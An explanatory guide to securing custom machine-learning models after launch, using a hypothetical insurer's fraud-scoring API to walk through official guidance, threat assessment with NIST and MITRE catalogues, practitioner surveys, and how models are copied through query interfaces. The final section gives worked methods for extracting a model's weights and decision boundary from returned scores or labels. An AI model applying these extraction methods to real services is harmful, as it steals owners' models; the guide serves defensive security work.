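# Protecting custom machine-learning systems in operation: threat assessment, model theft, misuse and the cost of security-by-design

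## What has to be protected once a machine-learning model is in use?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer finds patterns in example data, so no programmer has to write out the rules. The result is a model, a mathematical function that takes an input, such as the details of an insurance claim, and returns an output, such as a score for how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. During training, a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are close enough to the known answers in the training data. Running the finished model on a new input is called inference. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file can run the model.

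Users generally reach the model through a query interface and rarely get the model file. The interface is usually an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and read the replies.

Many organisations only use a model that another company has trained and hosts. In a custom machine-learning system, the owner trained the model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on the owner's own data. The owner therefore has weights and training data to protect, and carries more of the responsibility. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines developers as those who create or adapt a model, and system operators as those who embed it in their infrastructure or maintain it. An organisation that fills both roles has both sets of duties.

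A hypothetical insurer spent $2 million building a fraud-scoring model. Its 2,000 partner firms send claims to the model through an API and get a score back for each. Together they send 3 million queries a month, an average of 1,500 per partner, or about 50 a day.

### Assets and harms

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued joint guidelines for secure AI development with agencies from 16 other countries, among them the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023). The agencies list models, data, user feedback, prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments as assets to protect. Some of these represent a large investment, while logs and test reports belong on the list because they help an attacker, even though they are worth little in themselves. The query interface needs the same attention because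 it is the one part of the system that outsiders use every day.

| Asset | What it would be for the insurer (illustration) | Why an attacker would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file that turns claim details into a score | To run the model without paying to develop it, or to study it at leisure |
| Training data | Past claims, with a verdict on each | For the customer details, or to influence the next version |
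| Prompts | None for plain scoring; written instructions if the insurer adds a language model to summarise claims | To learn the rules and work around them |
| Logs | Records of who sent which claim and which score came back | For ready-made pairs of inputs and outputs |
| Query interface | The API that the 2,000 partners use, and the keys to it | For repeated tries against the live model |
| Documentation and test reports | Data sources, intended use, known weak points | To see where the model fails |

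An attacker with an account can copy a model without breaking in, by sending queries and training a substitute model on the answers. Security researchers call this model extraction. The owner's file stays in place, so nothing appears to be missing. Stealing the weights file gives the attacker the exact model, but requires an intrusion, a dishonest insider or a device that holds the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners treat theft as direct access and copying as indirect access. They recommend standard cybersecurity practice to protect the files, and controls on the query interface to guard against copying.

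Tampering with the weights, the data or the prompts makes the model's output untrustworthy. One form is poisoning, which the National Cyber Security Centre's *Machine learning principles* defines as introducing malicious data into training, so that the model malfunctions on a particular input or performs worse overall. Poisoning remains possible after launch if the owner retrains the model on data from daily operation, because outsiders supply some of that data.

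Misuse occurs when a customer, or someone with stolen credentials, uses the working model for a purpose that the owner forbids, leaving its files intact. In the insurer illustration, a fraudster with a partner's API key could submit fifty versions of one false claim to the model and file the version with the lowest score. Specialists call an input built to make a model err in this way an evasion attack. Official guidance is less thorough on misuse in general than on the other harms. In the UK government-commissioned *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, Sotiropoulos puts misuse out of scope but notes that access control, rate limits and monitoring could help to reduce it.

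### How a model differs from ordinary software

A reviewer can read the rule that produced a result in an ordinary program, but in a model the data and their labels determine the logic, according to the National Cyber Security Centre. The people who collect, clean and label the data therefore directly influence what the system does. Datasets also change constantly for legitimate reasons, which makes a malicious change hard to tell from a routine one. The agency recommends version control for datasets as well as code, with a record of who changed what and the ability to restore earlier versions.

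It is also less clear what counts as a defect. The international catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVE) covers weaknesses in a component that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a wider term, "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the design. Under that definition, an owner who never wrote down what the model is for has no standard for identifying flaws.

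Confirming a weakness takes more work too. With traditional software, defenders can establish that a vulnerability is present without exploiting it. According to *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, this seems less true of machine learning because the systems are more likely to be tailored to their users. The owner of a custom model probably has to try the attack on their own system, since no public entry will describe it.

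A flaw in a model's learned behaviour can take longer to repair than an ordinary software bug, because there are no specific lines of code to correct. Sometimes filtering the inputs or applying a rule to the outputs is enough; otherwise the owner has to change the data and retrain the model. The National Cyber Security Centre warns that a retrained model may give quite different results, particularly at the edges of the old model's competence, and may lose behaviour that was correct. Fixing one weakness can therefore introduce another. Fine-tuned models present a further difficulty. CERT/CC, a vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that updating is not always easy when a system depends on a specific version of a library or on a third party's model.

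Normal use also leaks information about the model. Every answer pairs an input with the model's output, and an attacker can use these pairs to train a substitute. In the insurer illustration, the average partner accumulates 18,000 pairs a year through normal use. More detailed answers make successful attacks more likely, but they also help users and engineers notice problems. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends matching the level of detail to the user's role, so that a partner might see a score and a maintenance engineer the figures behind it. This makes attacks harder but doesn't stop the leak, since some attacks need only the final decision.

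CISA's *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* argues that AI is software, and that the wider debate often overlooks everyday failings, such as model file formats that let an attacker run code. This is plainly right for API keys, servers and file permissions, and most of the controls in the official guides are ordinary ones. The argument is less useful for learned behaviour.

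### Four duties after launch

The 2023 guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The agencies want security to be a core requirement in all four stages, partly because, they argue, early investment prevents costly redesigns later. The part on operation and maintenance contains four duties.

Owners should monitor the system's behaviour by measuring outputs and performance closely enough to see both sudden and gradual changes, and should be able to tell an intrusion from drift, the natural change in data over time. After a hailstorm, for instance, the invented insurer would receive many more car claims and its average score would move. A poisoned update could move the average in the same way. The National Cyber Security Centre adds that an owner cannot rely on the model itself to reveal a rise in its error rate, so the insurer would need some outside check,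 such as investigators' findings on a sample of claims.

Owners should also log queries, within the limits of privacy law, so that staff can audit use and investigate a compromise. They may also check for inputs that look unlike the training data or that someone has crafted to mislead the model. A high rate of queries can be a sign of an attack, because many attacks query a model repeatedly, often much faster than a typical user would. The logs are sensitive, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want owners to protect them accordingly.

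The agencies recommend delivering updates automatically by default and treating a major update like a new version, which includes testing it. Changes to data, models or prompts can change the system's behaviour. Users should get help adjusting, for example through preview access or a versioned API, which lets a customer choose which version of the model to call.

The last duty is to share lessons by taking part in information-sharing communities, letting security researchers examine the system and report what they find, and publishing bulletins when a problem affects others. Channels for this are appearing. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes FLARE-AI, a system that passes reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, whose experts review them and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the developers. The owner of a one-off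 model has some reason to be selective about what to share. According to the National Cyber Security Centre, announcing which open model was fine-tuned can make an attack easier, because the attacker can practise on a model related to the target.

### The European standard and the UK code behind it

The guidelines describe general good practice. In January 2025 the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on them with numbered provisions, after a consultation in which 80% of respondents endorsed the proposal. ETSI, one of three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises (ETSI, 2026), published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and adopted the full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that the adoption procedure drew comments through national standards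 bodies in more than 30 countries. The standard kept the provisions on maintenance and disposal almost word for word.

The standard has 13 principles in five phases:

| Phase | Principles |
|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks; 2. Design for security as well as functionality and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate |
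| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain security updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly |

The phases before the last two also contain much that applies to a running system. Principle 6, for example, requires developers with an external API to apply controls against attacks through it, such as a limit on the rate of queries. Developers and operators must also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and keep tested incident and recovery plans.

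The choice of verb matters throughout. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as the UK government defines them for the code.

Principle 11 requires developers to provide security updates and patches where possible, tell system operators about them, and have contingency plans for when no update is possible. Operators are required to pass the updates on to end-users. The principle also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version, test its security again, and help operators evaluate the change. Sotiropoulos applies these provisions to a company that further trains an open classification model and hosts it as a fraud-detection service, a position close to the insurer's. The company would release updates in stages, with automated tests and a way to roll back, and would test the model against adversarial inputs after any major retraining. If an old version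 had to stay on a legacy platform, the company would isolate it from the rest of the network and monitor it more closely.

Principle 12 requires only that system operators log system and user actions. It recommends analysing those logs for anomalies and breaches, and monitoring the model's internal states and performance over time, so the requirement can be met without anyone reading the logs. In the fraud scenario, Sotiropoulos goes further and suggests an alert when the model flags unusually many transactions in a short period, followed by a review of whether new input data, drift or an attacker caused it. The company would also track how much weight the model gives to features such as amount, location and type of merchant. A sudden fall in the importance of location might mean that fraudsters have begun to hide where they are. A spike in usage may be a sign of extraction.

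Principle 13 requires an owner who transfers or retires a model to involve the data custodians, who control permissions over the data. An owner retiring a model must also securely delete the applicable data and configuration details, and Sotiropoulos includes the weights. Even an obsolete model remains a representation of its training data, and an attacker may be able to infer details of that data from it. However, the National Cyber Security Centre advises owners to consider how long they may need to explain or defend decisions based on a model's output. An insurer that refused claims because of a model's score might have to archive the old weights for years, and protect them for as long as it keeps them.

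### The operating stage in RAND's guide

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical list. RAND, a US research organisation, published the guide in February 2026 with a tool that suggests controls based on a user's answers. The guide has four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. All 15 families of controls in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* apply in the operate stage, and 11 apply in every stage. Monitoring the running system for anomalies begins only at deployment.

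For a model that customers use, such as the insurer's, the measures in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* start with access. Each application gets its own API token with only the privileges it needs, and the owner encrypts keys and credentials. Firewalls and gateways protect the API, and strict validation filters harmful or sensitive inputs. Staff monitor for unauthorised access and misuse and respond to what they find. Outsiders have a clear way to report harmful outputs and can earn a bounty for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its restrictions.

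The operate chapter of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* adds that owners should document and review every change to training data, model code and configuration. It also lists the threats each control reduces and ranks the controls by a weighted sum of those threats. RAND offers this ranking as a starting point, since an organisation's own risks may differ. The insurer would have reason to depart from it, because model theft appears against none of the controls in the table for customer-facing products, and only against regular security assessments in the table for internal use. RAND does say in the baseline list that monitoring makes extraction less likely, but the rate limits in the European standard would be more relevant to an owner whose main worry is copying.

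### What is voluntary

All of these documents are voluntary. The 2023 guidelines are recommendations, and the UK government calls its code voluntary, so even its "shall" provisions bind only those who choose to follow the code. Hodgson and colleagues do not intend their work to replace compliance frameworks or legal advice.

The European standard is easier to mistake for law because national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards, but that deadline did not apply to companies. The Estonian standards body's entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under related directives or regulations. The EU's AI Act does contain cybersecurity provisions, and a company that follows a harmonised standard can gain a legal presumption that it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains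 that this presumption arises once the EU's Official Journal carries a reference to the standard, and that two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for planning such standards. A separate draft on AI cybersecurity, CEN's *prEN 18282*, was still at the enquiry stage in May 2026.

Commercial pressure may lead the insurer to adopt EN 304 223 even though the law does not require it. Under principle 2 of the standard, an organisation that works with an external provider should ensure that the provider adheres to the standard. If some of the insurer's 2,000 partners adopt it, they will have reason to ask whether the insurer has done the same.

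## How is the threat to a particular system assessed?

Under the UK code and the European standard, owners should analyse the threats to their systems. The most important threats differ from system to system, so an insurer with a fraud model, for example, has to identify its own in a threat assessment. This is a written judgement of who might attack the system and how, how likely an attack is, and how much damage it would do. Security engineers call the process threat modelling. Sotiropoulos suggests that a company hosting a fraud-detection model should include a threat model in its deployment approval process.

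### The method step by step

1. Draw the system and its data flows. In the insurer illustration, a claim travels from a partner's software through the API to the model, a score travels back, and the logs keep both. A second flow runs from investigators' findings to the training data, and from there through a training run to the weights file on the server. Sotiropoulos wants the development environment in the model as well as the live service, and a check on what happens downstream. If the insurer pays low-scoring claims automatically, the payment system belongs in the drawing.

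2. List the assets, and mark on the drawing where each one sits and who can reach it. Microsoft, in its guidance on assessing AI security risk, adds a useful shortcut: data or systems that were critical before anyone added machine learning remain critical afterwards.

3. List the attackers by goal, knowledge and access. A partner may want free scoring, and already has a valid key and long experience of claims. A fraudster wants a payout and may know almost nothing about the model. An administrator may know everything and have access to the weights.

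4. Match each attacker to known techniques in a public catalogue. This catches attacks that the team would not have thought of, and lets the team strike out those for which no plausible attacker has the access.

5. Rate likelihood and impact. Microsoft divides likelihood into the availability of the model and the availability of attack techniques, while impact depends on the business. It recommends that security architects, machine-learning engineers and red-team members, who attack systems with permission, fill in the ratings together. The insurer should add a fraud investigator.

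6. Choose controls. The UK code requires system operators to consider what a control costs and how much risk the organisation tolerates. Sometimes the obvious control is impractical and another has to compensate for it. The insurer can't hide scores from partners who pay for them, but it can limit how many they request.

7. Record the remaining risk, who accepted it and why. Under the code, developers must tell system operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators must tell end-users. In Sotiropoulos's fraud scenario, the developers warn operators that some evasion attacks will still get through, so that the operators can monitor inputs for suspicious patterns. The record also gives the next assessor something to revise when the system changes.

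### What NIST and MITRE contribute

For step 4, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks that exploit how models learn from data. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers predictive models, such as the insurer's, separately from generative ones and gives each class of attack an identifier.

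Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models by whether they happen during training or after deployment, and by the attacker's goal. An availability attack disrupts the service, and an integrity attack makes the model produce the output the attacker wants. A privacy attack reveals something about the training data or the model, so copying a model counts as one.

The taxonomy also lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model, the inputs to the live model, and the source code. The fifth is query access, and the sixth concerns whether attackers can choose the labels on the training examples they tamper with. These distinctions help an assessor rule out attacks. A backdoor attack, for instance, teaches a model to respond to a hidden pattern, and usually requires control of both the training data and the live inputs. Most of the insurer's partners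 would control only the live inputs.

The remaining dimension is how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing but may be able to send queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. The insurer's partners would be gray-box attackers, because their own claims probably resemble the training data.

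According to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box evasion methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. The insurer's average partner sends 1,500 queries a month, so an attack of that size could fit within a month of ordinary traffic. The comparison is only rough, because an attacker can alter an image far more freely than a claim that has to match a policy and a repair bill.

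Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the application. They also leave conventional attacks on the surrounding platform to other taxonomies, so an assessor who relied on the NIST taxonomy alone would have no entry for an intruder who downloads the weights.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI-enabled systems, with mitigations. It also contains case studies. Since September 2025 each technique has carried a maturity grade, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as follows:

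| Grade | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system |
| Realized | A threat actor used it in a real incident |

The grades are useful for filling in the likelihood column. A team that rates a technique as highly likely when it is graded only as feasible should be able to explain why. The grades don't account for the target, however, so an attack that criminals have used on a chatbot may have no equivalent for a claims-scoring system.

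MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers ordinary intrusions, so the leaked weights file belongs there. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release added techniques that focus on AI. MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework, a model of how fraudsters behave, may suit the insurer's second threat better than any catalogue of attacks on AI.

### A register for the insurer

The register below is an example, and its ratings are first guesses. The third column gives only the end of each NIST identifier, so .031 stands for NISTAML.031.

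| Threat | Attacker's goal and access | Catalogue entry | Likelihood | Impact | First control | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A partner copies the model | Free scoring; a valid key | NIST: model extraction (.031) | Medium | Medium | Query limits for each partner | Slow copying at normal volumes |
| Fraudsters probe for claims that pass | Payouts; a stolen key or a dishonest employee at a partner | NIST: black-box evasion (.025) | High | High | Alerts on near-identical claims | A few tries on each claim |
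| The weights file leaks | Resale or study; an insider or intruder who can reach the file | ATT&CK | Low | High | Access for a few named staff | A trusted administrator could still copy it |
| Someone corrupts the retraining data | Approval for one type of claim; influence over recorded outcomes | NIST: targeted poisoning (.024) | Low | High | Checks on new labels | Small changes that look like honest errors |
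| An outsider tests whether a person's claim was in the training data | Private information; query access | NIST: membership inference (.033) | Low | Medium | Less detailed scores | Some leakage in every answer |
| A tampered library or model file runs hostile code | A way into the network; control of a supplier's component | ATT&CK; NIST: supply-chain attacks (.05) | Medium | High | Scans and an internal store of approved components | Flaws that scanners miss |

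One threat can make another easier to carry out, even though each has its own row. A fraudster who obtains the leaked weights can test claims on a private machine, where no query limit applies and the insurer has no logs. A copied model can be used in nearly the same way. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and then use those inputs on the original. The impact of the first and third threats should therefore include some of the losses from the second. A team that rates each row in isolation will tend to leave those losses out.

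### Why two assessors can disagree

Published guidance already produces different rankings. For a fraud-detection system, Sotiropoulos gives poisoning, backdoor and evasion attacks high priority, because they can lead to costly fraudulent transactions. Microsoft offers a sample matrix for organisations in general. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, multiplying its likelihood by its impact gives these scores:

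| Attack | Microsoft's likelihood | Microsoft's impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | High | Medium | 6 |
| Inversion (reconstructing training data) | Medium | High | 6 |
| Inference | Medium | Medium | 4 |
| Extraction | High | Low | 3 |
| Poisoning | Low | High | 3 |

Sotiropoulos ranks poisoning near the top, but it is joint last here. Multiplying the scores is a common convention, not part of Microsoft's method, and it is crude because a "high" impact is not necessarily three times a "low" one. Assessors can disagree even when they use the same guide, since Microsoft's suggested severity levels place models trained on sensitive personal data under both "critical" and "high".

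Now suppose that two of the insurer's managers rate the same three threats (illustration, likelihood times impact):

| Threat | Head of fraud | Commercial director |
|---|---|---|
| A partner copies the model | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Fraudsters probe for claims that pass | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| The weights file leaks | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

The head of fraud argues that the insurer loses money on every false claim that passes, but still has its model after a partner copies it. The commercial director argues that partners pay for the model, and one with a copy could stop paying or start selling scores to the others, whereas investigators may still catch a false claim later. Both positions are reasonable, and the managers can settle much of the dispute over impact by looking up how much revenue the partners bring in and how much the insurer loses to fraud.

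Likelihood is harder to assess, and it can decide whether a control is worth buying. Suppose a successful copy would cost the insurer the full $2 million it spent on the model, and a control costing $150,000 a year would prevent copying entirely. If the chance of copying is 5% a year, the expected annual loss is $100,000 and the control is too expensive. At 20%, the expected loss is $400,000 and the control is well worth buying. The break-even point is 7.5%. Ratings like "low" and "medium" could each mean a chance above or below that, so it matters whether anyone has measured how often these attacks happen.

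### What practitioners have reported

In the earliest of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose model stealing and only two chose adversarial examples, the kind of evasion that heads the insurer's register. The researchers found that 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer lacked the right tools to secure their models, although their introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. One analyst was more worried about phishing and malware, and said of attacks on models, "This looks futuristic".

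Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked about experience as well. Of 139 practitioners, 24 (17.3%) had encountered some circumvention of an AI system. Their descriptions break down like this:

| What the respondents described | Number | Share of 139 |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 | 2.2% |
| Poisoning | 2 | 1.4% |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 | 4.3% |
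| Other security incidents, such as botnets | 4 | 2.9% |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 | 6.5% |

No respondent described a stolen model. In two of the five clear cases, both evasion reports about autonomous vehicles, the respondents doubted that anyone had acted deliberately. Leaving those two out gives 3 of 139, or about 2%. Adding every unclassifiable reply and every data breach to the five gives 20 of 139, or about 14%. The insurer's break-even point lies inside that range, but the range doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below it. The question had no time limit, so the answers are not annual rates, and only about 5% of the sample came from finance and insurance.

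The individual replies are more informative than the totals. One respondent reported that staff who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which gives the insurer a reason to consider its own claims handlers as a source of poisoning. Another had seen users try different comments to learn what would trigger a spam filter, then share their findings. This closely resembles fraudsters probing a claims model, but the respondent mentioned it in answer to a different question, and it is not among the five.

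*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a later survey of 271 practitioners on what outsiders could access. All six attack types examined were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access than was realistic. Studies of model stealing and black-box evasion assumed unrealistically many queries, and most academic poisoning attacks need to alter more than 1% of the training data. If the insurer's 2,000 partners supplied equal shares of the claims it trains on, each would control 0.05%, and 20 would have to collude to reach 1%. This supports a low rating for poisoning by partners, but not zero, because some attacks work by altering only a small share of the data.

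More recent figures do not supply the missing rate. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Participants with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while a machine-learning background made no statistically detectable difference. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, but Grosse and colleagues also found in 2022 that prior knowledge of such attacks was associated with greater concern, although having experienced a circumvention was not. A threat rating may therefore depend partly on who does the rating, which is a good reason to follow Microsoft's advice and include people from different professions.

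MITRE listed 33 ATLAS case studies in September 2025, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* later counted 42. Cunningham and Dotter report more than 20 new ones from a project that ended with the April 2026 update. Part of this growth reflects extra effort, since the project had 16 contributing companies, five of them banks, and MITRE moved to monthly releases. Not every case study describes a crime. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mainly from ATLAS and objected that some were the work of academics without malice, or would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted. Vassilev and colleagues describe several ATLAS entries on malware and email filters as researchers' demonstrations that led to no real-world attacks. The number of cases also cannot be used to calculate the probability of an attack, because no catalogue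 records how many systems went unattacked.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of the research on evasion relies on gradients. A gradient shows how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so an attacker can use it to find the most effective small alteration. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient directly, but can estimate it through repeated queries if the model's detailed scores are visible.

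Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and academia, argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". They could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to carry out a real attack, according to the summary in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). Vassilev and colleagues describe one of the group's cases, a commercial detector of phishing pages that passed uncertain images to human analysts. The group found that attackers had manipulated 100 of 4,600 such images, about 2%. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

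*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to systems that detect network intrusions. Real attackers cannot see the gradients, outsiders are not meant to query the detector, and the features of network traffic are too interdependent to manipulate freely. Most defences against gradient attacks are therefore expensive and achieve little. Only part of this applies to the insurer. Its gradients stay hidden as long as the weights do, and the details of a claim also constrain one another, but the insurer built its API so that outsiders could query the model.

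Attackers can also work without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who makes random changes, keeps whichever works best and repeats. A fraudster who submits fifty versions of a claim does much the same by hand. The finding of Apruzzese and colleagues is therefore a good reason for the insurer not to spend heavily on defences against mathematically sophisticated attacks, but it does little to justify a lower rating for probing.

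Another objection is that attacks may have happened without being reported, and there is some evidence for this. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that security engineers were mostly unable to detect attacks on machine-learning systems. One person declined to take part in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues for confidentiality reasons, and nine of those who reported a circumvention gave no usable details. The phishing sample contained only images that had made the detector uncertain. Images that fooled the detector completely would never have reached the analysts, so the sample may omit the more skilful attacks.

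However, this objection justifies only a wider range of estimates, not a higher one, because a lack of reported attacks is consistent with attacks being either common but hidden or rare. Where a service has looked for attacks and money was at stake, it has sometimes found many. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-verification company, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, when fraudsters were trying to claim pandemic unemployment benefits. They used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. This is the closest parallel to the insurer's position, and it supports the high rating for probing. However, it isn't evidence about copying, and the rate of attacks can't be calculated without the total number of checks.

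The insurer can get a better figure from its own records. For example, investigators could take 500 confirmed false claims and search the query logs for near-identical versions submitted beforehand. If they found 25, the share would be 5%, plus or minus about two percentage points. If they found none, the true share could still be as high as 0.6% at the 95% confidence level. They should also check a random sample of paid claims, because a false claim that succeeds after probing is paid and not confirmed as false.

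## How can a model be copied through its own query interface?

The work needed to copy a model depends on the type of model and on what the interface returns. Copying the simplest models takes a few dozen queries and some school algebra. The amount of work is easier to establish than how often anyone copies a model, which surveys do not show.

### Solving for the weights

A logistic regression, a popular model for yes-or-no predictions, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a constant called the bias. A fixed formula, 1 / (1 + e^−t), then turns the total t into a probability between 0 and 1. A model with d inputs has d weights and one bias, so an attacker has to find d + 1 numbers.

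The formula is reversible. If the interface returns a probability p, the attacker can calculate its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and this equals t. Each answer therefore supplies one linear equation, and d + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for everything. Take a model with two inputs, weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. The attacker knows none of these numbers and sends three queries:

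| Input | Probability returned | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | The bias is 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | The first weight is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | The second weight is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

A query is suitable if the attacker could not have worked out its answer from earlier answers. After the first two queries above, asking about (2, 0) would add no information, because the attacker can already work out that its log-odds are 4.5.

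In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried this on logistic regressions trained on public datasets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested. At Google's minimum price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, a copy cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depends on how many inputs the model has, not on the size of the training set. As an illustration, if the insurer's model were a logistic regression with 200 inputs, copying it would take 201 queries, which the average partner would send in about four days.

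In practice the attacker also has to know which numbers enter the model. Amazon's service, for example, sorted numeric inputs into bins before they reached the model. Tramèr and colleagues found the edges of the bins by changing one input at a time until the output changed, and then solved the equations as before. An exact copy of a model that predicted people's income took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. The researchers attacked only models in their own accounts. The insurer's model might be harder to copy if the insurer added each claimant's history from its own files, because partners would then see only part of the input.

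Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no splits, have no formula to reverse. But the confidence value at the end of each path is often unique, so it identifies the path an input took. The attacker can find where each split lies by changing one value in the input at a time. A credit-risk tree with 26 end points, hosted by the company BigML, took 1,150 queries to copy exactly. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that models which combine many trees would be harder to copy, but did not test this.

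Small neural networks have more unknowns, and their equations can't be solved directly, so the attacker estimates the unknowns and improves the estimates step by step. For one network with 2,225 unknowns, a copy built from half that many queries agreed with the original on 98.2% of test inputs. A copy built from 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96%.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

Rounding introduces an error into each equation. In the two-input example, it would have this effect:

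| What the interface returns | Answers to the three queries | Recovered weights and bias |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.622..., 0.924..., 0.378... | 2, −1 and 0.5 |
| Two decimals | 0.62, 0.92, 0.38 | 1.95, −0.98 and 0.49 |
| One decimal | 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 1.79, −0.81 and 0.41 |
| Label only | Yes, yes, no | None yet |

An attacker can reduce these errors by sending more queries than there are unknowns and looking for the best overall fit. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the outputs of models with several classes to four or five decimals, the attack worked just as well. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than copying from labels alone.

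With labels alone, the attacker looks for points where the answer changes. In the example, (0, 0) returns yes and (0, 1) returns no, so the answer changes somewhere between them. Halving the interval ten times locates the change at (0, 0.5), to within a thousandth. A similar search between (0, 1) and (1, 1) finds a second point at (0.25, 1). The line through these two points is the model's decision boundary, and the attacker has found it with a little over 20 queries instead of three. The copy would give the right labels but could not reproduce the scores, because a model with weights of 4 and −2 and a bias of 1 has the same boundary.

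On real datasets, this kind of search took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations. A method that needs fewer queries is to train a rough copy, query the original where the copy is least certain, and then retrain. This reached over 99% agreement with the original after 827 queries on average. The difference in the number of queries was larger for small neural networks, where 5,410 queries gave over 99.9% agreement when the interface returned probabilities, and 108,200 gave 99.2% when it returned only labels.

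### A good copy or an exact one

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a copy's accuracy from its fidelity. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the correct answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, even when that answer is wrong. The strictest goal is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input.

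Suppose the insurer's model and a copy of it each classify 90% of claims correctly. If they make the same mistakes, they always agree, but if their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on 20% of claims. A partner who wants free scoring would be content with either copy. A fraudster needs the copy that makes the same mistakes, in order to find claims that the insurer's model wrongly passes. Jagielski and colleagues call the partner's motive theft and the fraudster's reconnaissance. Fidelity to the insurer's model also helps an attacker find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

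High accuracy is easier to achieve than close agreement with the original, because training involves chance. The initial weights and the order of the examples are random, so two models trained on identical data end up slightly different. To measure this effect, Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly copied a classifier of clothing images. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images. Giving the attacker the original's starting weights and data order raised this only to 93.7%. On images designed to fool the original, agreement was between 65% and 74%.

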